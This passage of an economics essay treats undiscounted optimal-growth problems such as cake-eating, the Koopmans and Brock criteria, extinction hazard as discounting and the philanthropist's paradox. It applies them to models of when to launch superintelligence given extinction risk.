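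Lengthening a finite plan has the same result. The best plan for T periods has slices of 1/T, which vanish as T grows. Cai and Nitta (2008), in *Constructing the Optimal Solutions to the Undiscounted Continuous-Time Infinite Horizon Optimization Problems*, offer a condition under which the limit of the best finite plans is optimal in Brock's sense. The welfare gap between the limit path and the best T-period plan must become negligible as a fraction of total welfare on the limit path. The cake problem fails this condition because the limit path has no welfare. But the condition looks too weak as a general guarantee. If two running totals are T + 1 and T, their ratio approaches 1, yet the first is always one unit ahead. The last step of the proof does not account for this possibility.

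### Growth models with several goods

In Koopmans's 1965 economy, with welfare counted per head, the path to the golden rule is optimal under catching-up. If the planner weights welfare by a growing population, no path is optimal under overtaking or catching-up either, because any path can be improved by saving more now and consuming the proceeds later.

Optimal paths are harder to guarantee in economies with several sectors. Fabbri and colleagues trace the results back to Gale, who showed in 1967 that one can't in general prove that an optimal path exists if more than one capital stock satisfies the golden rule. Brock proved in 1970 that a unique golden rule ensures a maximal path, and gave an example in which staying at the golden rule is maximal but not optimal. In 1973 Bezalel Peleg pointed out that no path is optimal in that example, so a unique golden rule doesn't guarantee an optimal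 path without further assumptions.

The Brock–Peleg example has one capital good and divides time into periods. Brock and Alain Haurie conjectured in 1976 that a failure of this kind in continuous time would need at least two capital goods. Fabbri and colleagues confirmed this for growth models, using an economy with two capital goods, one consumption good and a fixed supply of labour. Welfare in this economy equals consumption, and the only golden rule provides 2/9 of a unit of consumption per unit of time.

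Near the golden rule, this economy can also follow cycles in which the two capital stocks circle their golden rule levels. A cycle takes about 3.6 units of time, and consumption over a full cycle averages exactly 2/9. Suppose the economy starts at the golden rule, briefly stops making capital goods to consume more, and then follows a cycle from its slightly smaller stocks. At the same point in every later cycle, its total consumption so far exceeds the golden rule path's total by at least a fixed amount. The golden rule path is therefore not optimal. It is still maximal, because its total catches up at other points in each cycle.

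No third path can be optimal. To be optimal, it would have to keep up with both of the others. It would then be ahead of the golden rule path by a fixed amount during part of every cycle, and never behind by more than an amount that shrinks to zero, so its average lead would be positive. But on any path that keeps up with the golden rule path, the capital stocks average out to their golden rule levels, so the average lead must be zero or less.

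With a small positive discount rate, the cycles near the golden rule are optimal for economies that start on them, so here too the failure appears only at ρ = 0. It is much narrower than the cake's, since maximal paths exist from every starting point. It also depends on welfare being proportional to consumption. If extra consumption were worth less to richer people, fluctuating around 2/9 would be worse than a constant 2/9, and the cycles would fall further behind with each turn. Fabbri and colleagues counted only four earlier published examples of non-existence, including Brock and Peleg's.

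### Alternatives and what they give up

One response is to make fewer comparisons. Under a criterion that Basu and Mitra proposed in 2007, path x is at least as good as path y if there is a date by which x has at least as large a total and after which x is at least as good in every period. This leaves paths unranked if the lead switches between them for ever, as it does with the two alternating streams. There is still no best plan for the cake, because evening out two slices changes only two dates and raises the total, so every plan has a better one.

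Under anonymity and strong Pareto alone, every plan that eats the whole cake is maximal, because swapping consumption between dates never creates more cake. A best plan fails to exist only when the planner also weighs one generation's gain against another's loss.

Asheim and Buchholz report a result from their work with Tungodden that guarantees maximal paths, but only in productive economies. The cake economy isn't productive, since it can't sustain any positive level of consumption for ever. If the cake grew by 2% a period, people could eat about 0.0196 of the original cake in every period for ever, and that plan would be maximal. Many other plans would be maximal too, and the two conditions don't determine which to choose.

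A planner who does want to choose, and who uses u(c) = √c, again has no best plan. Each unit of consumption postponed by one period yields 1.02 units, so with this utility function the planner wants consumption to grow by about 4% a period. A cake growing at 2% can't support that. With η = 2 instead, the planner wants growth of about 1%, and an optimum exists.

Streams can also be ranked by their long-run average. *Impartial utilitarianism on infinite utility streams* (2025) derives this ranking from new sets of axioms, for a restricted class of streams. The two alternating streams are equally good under this ranking, since each averages 1/2. But nothing that happens to a finite number of generations affects the ranking. In the cake example, total welfare over T periods can't exceed √T, so the average is at most 1/√T and tends to zero on every plan. Every plan is therefore optimal, including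 never eating any cake.

Graciela Chichilnisky's 1996 criterion adds a discounted sum to the long-run average, with a fixed weight on each, so that neither the present nor the distant future alone determines the choice. Shiell accepts that it is complete and balanced, but objects that it treats neither individuals nor generations impartially. It also doesn't guarantee a best path. In the illustrative economy with 25 units of capital per worker, a planner who discounts at 1% would keep capital at that level and consume 0.75. The long-run average is highest if consumption eventually approaches 1. The planner can achieve that average by holding capital steady for T years and then saving to reach the golden rule. Starting later reduces the weight of the sacrifice in the discounted sum and leaves the average unchanged, so it is always better to wait longer. But if the planner waits for ever, the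 average stays at the lower level.

Researchers also continue to work on numerical rankings. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) keeps anonymity but weakens the Pareto condition, because Basu and Mitra proved in 2003 that no numerical function can satisfy both anonymity and the strong Pareto condition. Even when a function assigns a number to every path, there may be no feasible path with the highest number.

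Shiell's own proposal addresses Koopmans's population-weighted case. It excludes every path on which consumption per head ever falls. Consumption per head can't stay above the golden-rule level forever, so any path that exceeds this level is excluded, and there is no reason to keep saving for a later period of higher consumption. Among the remaining paths, an optimum exists under the overtaking criterion, even with ρ = 0 and full population weights. An economy that starts with too little capital builds it up to the golden-rule level and stays there.

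Shiell then puts the same idea into the objective itself, by penalising every departure from golden rule welfare, above as well as below:

minimise the sum over time of e^(nt) × |u(c) − u(c*)|

Shiell defends this as a contract between generations, in which earlier generations save and later ones agree to consume no more than c*. The drawback is clearest in an economy that inherits more capital than the golden rule requires. People could consume the excess and then settle at c* without making anyone later worse off. Both versions of the proposal require them to hold consumption at c* from the start, which violates strong Pareto. Shiell shows that the revised objective can even favour a path on which everyone is worse off.

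Shiell accepts these violations as part of the contract and is more troubled that the target c* depends on technology, because a new production method would then change what counts as a fair share. I find the loss of Pareto harder to accept. The ban on falling consumption is also of little use outside productive economies, since with a cake to divide over time, the only plan it permits is to eat nothing.

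## Extinction risk, endless postponement and the timing of advanced AI

The cake economy has no best undiscounted plan because the planner can always spread the cake over more periods. Koopmans (1974) changed this in *Proof for a Case where Discounting Advances the Doomsday* by assuming that people need a minimum amount of the resource to stay alive.

### Discounting and an earlier doomsday

In this model, the population is constant until the resource runs out, and then everyone dies. Welfare v(r) is zero at the minimum consumption needed to survive and rises with consumption r at a decreasing rate. The stock eventually runs out even if everyone consumes only the minimum, so there is a latest possible date of extinction. Koopmans proved that exactly one optimal path exists for every discount rate ρ of zero or more.

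At ρ = 0, consumption stays constant until the end, at the level where

v(r) = r × v′(r)

An extra year at level r adds v(r) to total welfare but takes r units from the other years, where each unit was worth v′(r). At the optimum the gain equals the loss, so v(r) = r v′(r).

Suppose the stock is 1,000 units, the minimum is 1 unit a year and v(r) = √(r − 1). If people consumed only the minimum, they could survive for 1,000 years, but total welfare would be zero. The best undiscounted plan is to consume 2 units a year for 500 years. With a positive discount rate, consumption starts higher and falls to 2 units just as the stock runs out.

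| Discount rate ρ | Consumption at the start | Years until extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 500 |
| 0.1% | 3.2 | 396 |
| 1% | 19.1 | 145 |

These dates depend heavily on which level of welfare counts as zero. If every level is raised by 1, so that life at the minimum is worth 1 instead of 0, the best undiscounted plan lasts about 854 years. Adding a constant would not change the best plan if the end date were fixed, but here the planner chooses how many years of life there will be. Koopmans noted that the scale needs a fixed point of this kind whenever population size is a choice.

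### Astronomical waste

In the 1974 model, people can only use up what they have. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a future that could be vastly larger than the present and asked how much it matters when that future begins. Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has 10^13 stars, that each could power 10^42 computer operations per second, and that simulating a human brain takes 10^17 operations per second. That is enough to simulate 10^38 people at once. If each life lasts a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster means losing about 3 × 10^28 potential lives, which Bostrom rounds up to 10^29. With ten billion biological humans around each star instead, the loss is about 3 × 10^13 potential lives per second.

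Bostrom concludes that reducing extinction risk matters more than speeding up technological progress, even though these figures seem to favour the fastest possible progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people can realistically cause lasts years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years and its value is spread evenly, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of that value. Raising the chance of reaching that future from 99% to 100% would make up for about the same loss. If the chance starts at 50%, raising it by one percentage point would justify a delay of nearly 20 million years.

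This argument compares options, so it needs a ranking but not a best path. A planner can prefer a safe launch in fifty years to a dangerous one today without knowing whether some third date is better than both. Bostrom goes further with the maxim "Minimize existential risk!", where existential risk covers extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. People can follow this maxim only if there is a lowest level of risk that they can reach. If each extra year of waiting lowers the risk a little, no launch date minimises it.

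Bostrom doesn't cite Koopmans, but he touches on the same difficulty in a footnote. He suggests that utilitarians may have to compromise on their rejection of discounting if their actions could affect infinitely many people, a possibility he sets aside.

### Extinction hazard as a discount rate

Even a planner who gives all generations equal weight has a reason to discount later welfare, because later people may never exist. A hazard rate measures the chance of a catastrophe in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of how fast to develop AI, gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month, which adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the chance of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%.

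With a constant extinction hazard h, the chance that humanity is still alive at date t is e^(−ht). If population grows at rate n and each person counts equally, the weight on average welfare at date t is

e^(nt) × e^(−ht) = e^((n − h)t)

When utility is weighted by population, an extinction hazard can replace the discount rate that Koopmans found necessary, but a best path exists only if the hazard h is at least the population growth rate n. With n = 1%, the hazard must be at least 1% a year, which gives humanity an expected future of no more than a century. At a hazard of 0.1%, the weights on future utility still grow by 0.9% a year, so the splurge is still worth postponing.

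Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental utilitarianism and intergenerational equity with extinction discounting*, give a more general condition for treating people equally under a given extinction risk. Their approach is well defined if and only if the expected number of people who ever live is finite. With constant rates, the extinction rate h must be strictly greater than the population growth rate n. This is slightly stricter than the condition for a best path to exist, since Koopmans's economy has an optimum when h = n, although the expected number of people is then infinite.

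The extinction hazard may also fall over time, as humanity gets through a dangerous period and becomes safer. Suppose it starts at 1% a year and shrinks by a factor of e every 50 years. The hazards over all future time then add up to 0.5, and the chance of surviving for ever is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. Expected undiscounted welfare is therefore infinite even if the population never grows. Expected welfare can be infinite even if extinction is certain. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, mention the case where the chance of surviving to date t is 1/t, which falls to zero, but too slowly for the expected lifespan to be finite.

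A lasting fall in extinction risk is plausible in some growth models. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that technology can lower risk by providing safety measures and by making people rich enough to want to pay for them. But in an earlier version of the model, as Growiec and Prettner describe it, humanity avoids extinction only if the share of output it consumes approaches zero fast enough. People can still become richer if output grows faster than that share shrinks.

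If lasting survival is possible, a 61% chance of it and a 62% chance both have infinite expected value, so comparing totals cannot rank them. The overtaking criterion ranks the 62% chance higher, because the extra percentage point applies to every year of an endless future and the expected gain eventually exceeds any finite loss. A planner who follows this criterion will make any finite sacrifice for any increase in the chance of lasting survival.

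Treating the hazard as a discount rate is reasonable for decisions that don't affect it, such as how much to save for retirement, but it can mislead when the decision is about the hazard itself. Suppose a one-off measure cuts this year's extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points. If the hazard is otherwise 0.1% a year, the expected future is 1,000 years long and the measure adds one expected year. If the hazard is 1%, the expected future is 100 years and the measure adds about five weeks. Growiec and Prettner draw attention to this kind of effect in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), subtitled "Acknowledging Extinction Risk Reduces the Incentive to Prevent It". By contrast, permanently halving a 1% hazard adds 100 expected years.

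### A finite universe

Perhaps the endless future is only a mathematical idealisation. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argue from physics that we can reach only a finite part of the universe and create only finite value in it. Economic growth of 2% a year for 100,000 years would multiply output by 10^860. Because nothing travels faster than light, the matter within reach grows at most with the cube of time, so exponential growth must eventually stop. By their estimate, the Milky Way and its surroundings contain enough mass for about 4 × 10^40 human bodies. A population of 8 billion growing at 1% a year would reach that number in about 7,000 years.

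If population grows only with the cube of time, any constant extinction hazard above zero eventually outweighs that growth and keeps the expected number of people who ever live finite, which helps Koopmans's planner. A definite end to the future would also help, because it would make the planner's problem finite, and in the 1965 economy a finite problem has a best plan.

That plan may still be very demanding. Shiell proved that with full population weights and no discounting, initial consumption falls towards zero as the horizon lengthens. The proof assumes that population grows exponentially forever, which is physically impossible, but 7,000 years of such growth is enough to make the sacrifice severe.

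Sandberg and Manheim accept that current physics could be wrong in a way that allows infinite value. A planner who maximises expected value and gives this even a tiny probability still faces infinite totals. Sandberg and Manheim reply that the usual arguments for considering only expected value depend on repeated gambles or on trades that cancel the risk, and neither applies to a single question about the laws of nature. The reply is fair, but it gives up simple expected-value maximisation in the cases where the infinities matter, so assuming a finite universe doesn't solve the problem by itself.

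### When to launch a risky technology

Postponement can also concern a single decision. Suppose that a new technology would make life much better for as long as humanity lasts, but that launching it could cause extinction. If people launch it after t years, the risk is

0.2 × e^(−t/50)

In this illustration, which is not a forecast, the risk that launching advanced AI causes extinction is 20% if the launch happens today, 7.4% in 50 years and 2.7% in 100 years. Each year after a successful launch counts as one unit of welfare, and each year before it counts as zero.

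With an endless future, no discounting and no other danger, it is always better to wait longer. Launching in year 200 instead of year 100 gives up about 97 expected units during the extra century, but lowers the risk by 2.3 percentage points. The benefit of that lower risk recurs every year, so the later launch is ahead in total from about year 4,400. The same reasoning favours year 300 over year 200, and so on. But if people wait for ever, they get nothing. This has the same structure as Koopmans's postponed splurge, even though population is constant and nobody is saving capital.

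If the future instead ends after a billion years, there is a best launch date. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the reduction in risk, multiplied by the remaining billion years, is worth more than the year lost by waiting. This stops being true after about 760 years, when the risk of launching has fallen to about one in 20 million. The best wait depends little on how good life is before the launch. If it is already 90% as good as life afterwards, the best wait is about 875 years.

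The result changes much more if waiting is dangerous, for example if humanity faces a constant extinction hazard until the launch and a successful launch removes it.

| Yearly hazard while waiting | Best wait | Risk at launch | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 185 years | 0.5% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 72 years | 4.8% | 89% |
| 0.5% or more | launch at once | 20% | 80% |

These dates hold even if the future after the launch is endless, because the hazard means that waiting lowers the chance of ever reaching it. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, a 760-year wait leaves only a 47% chance of surviving until the launch. A planner who faces no hazard but discounts welfare at 0.1% a year also waits 72 years, though only this planner values later lives less.

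A best launch date exists only if the hazard does not fade too fast. If it starts at 0.1% and falls by a factor of e every 100 years, the best wait is about 140 years. If it falls by a factor of e every 25 years, the risk of waiting shrinks faster than the safety gains from waiting longer, so it is never best to launch. The best date therefore depends on how fast the hazard falls relative to those safety gains, and both rates would be hard to estimate well.

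### The philanthropist's paradox

Donors can face the same problem. Suppose a donor doesn't discount, a dollar does the same good whenever someone spends it, and the donor's investments earn 5% a year. The donor can do 5% more good by waiting until next year, so it is better to wait. The same is true every year, so the donor never gives anything.

Giving away a fixed share of the fund each year doesn't produce a best plan either. Giving 2% a year does more good at first than giving 1%, but the fund grows more slowly, and after about 95 years giving 1% has done more good in total. Giving 0.5% eventually does better still, but giving nothing does no good.

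A more promising approach is to question the assumption that a dollar always does the same good. If the people the donor wants to help become 2% richer each year and η = 2, the value of a dollar to them falls by about 4% a year. The 5% return is then worth only about 1%, and a 1% yearly chance of losing the fund is enough to cancel it. The donor may also eventually have enough money to solve the problem. If the world has a known end, the donor must give before then for the money to be useful, although the best plan might be to wait until shortly before it.

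Some people would accept that there is no best date, just as there is no largest number, and choose a date that does a great deal of good. This seems sensible for a donor who can pick one date and keep to it. But trustees who reconsider the choice every year will always find a reason to wait another.

Caring only about people who are alive at the time of the decision doesn't necessarily prevent endless postponement. In 2017, such a donor may want to invest for 50 years and then spend the money while many of those people are still alive. But in 2067 a different set of people is alive, and the same reasoning favours investing for another 50 years. The money may then go to people who didn't matter to the donor in 2017. A binding instruction to spend it in 2067 would prevent this, but the donor would regret the instruction when that year came.

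### Models of when to build superintelligence

Recent work on AI applies this kind of reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Growiec and Prettner use the growth theory Koopmans helped to create, citing his 1965 paper, along with Ramsey and David Cass, for the standard planner's problem. They multiply welfare at each date by the chance that humanity has survived until then. They note that at zero discounting a future without extinction has infinite value, while any future that ends has finite value.

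Their simulations use discount rates from 0.2% to 5%. They point out that these can represent a planner who counts every person equally if the rate is read as ρ − n. With ρ = 0 and a growing population, that rate would be negative, so the simulations don't cover the case for which Koopmans found no optimum.

Within that range, much depends on whether welfare has a ceiling. Suppose people consume ten times the subsistence level and welfare is 1 − 1/C, where C is consumption as a multiple of subsistence. Welfare is 0.9 now and can never exceed 1. A planner who would otherwise keep consumption at this level should reject even unlimited wealth if it comes with more than a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Logarithmic welfare has no ceiling, so a large enough gain can justify a much greater risk. Growiec and Prettner prefer the version with a ceiling and conclude that the world invests far too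 little in AI safety. Bostrom (2026) reports in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that, in a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, how long a planner should run growth-boosting but dangerous AI also depends strongly on how fast extra consumption loses its value.

Bostrom's 2026 model counts only the interests of people alive today. It assumes that they have 40 more years to live on average, and that successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by curing disease and ageing. Launching at once then increases life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone is below about 97%. When launching later is safer, the best delay is often no more than a few years, because people keep dying in the meantime. The illustration above, in which the risk starts at 20% and declines, also favours launching at once if each person has a 2.5% chance of dying each year before the launch.

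A higher discount rate brings extinction forward in Koopmans's 1974 model, but in Bostrom's basic model it delays the launch of advanced AI, which might cause extinction. The delay occurs because discounting makes the centuries of extra life after a launch count for less, while the risk of dying soon keeps nearly all its weight. If life after the launch is much better than life before it, a higher discount rate can instead bring the launch forward, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner.

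Bostrom adds that even if people stopped dying, it could still be best to launch eventually, provided that life afterwards is much better, safety keeps improving and the discount rate isn't trivial. Without deaths or discounting, and with an endless future, the launch never comes. Bostrom's survey of earlier timing models doesn't mention Koopmans, though their problems share a structure. Endless postponement would be hardest to avoid in an analysis focused on minimising existential risk. In an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that such an analysis was part of the original plan but "might never get done".

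In practice, waiting for superintelligence is unlikely to be free of risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticise models in which a world without further progress is perfectly safe, and argue that total risk is typically lowest at a positive rate of technological growth. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* includes a hazard that accumulates each month a model of a given capability is in use, so a pause carries its own risk if powerful AI is already in use. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs similar dangers and finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more.

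All these calculations address what someone who controls the date should do, but competition can push toward earlier deployment. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), rivals decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence, and a catastrophe would harm all of them. The loss appears in every rival's payoff and cancels out of the condition that determines when they deploy, so in this model even a larger catastrophe does not delay deployment.

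According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research and making AI companies more transparent. A fixed date prevents endless postponement as long as governments and companies don't reopen the question in 2040.
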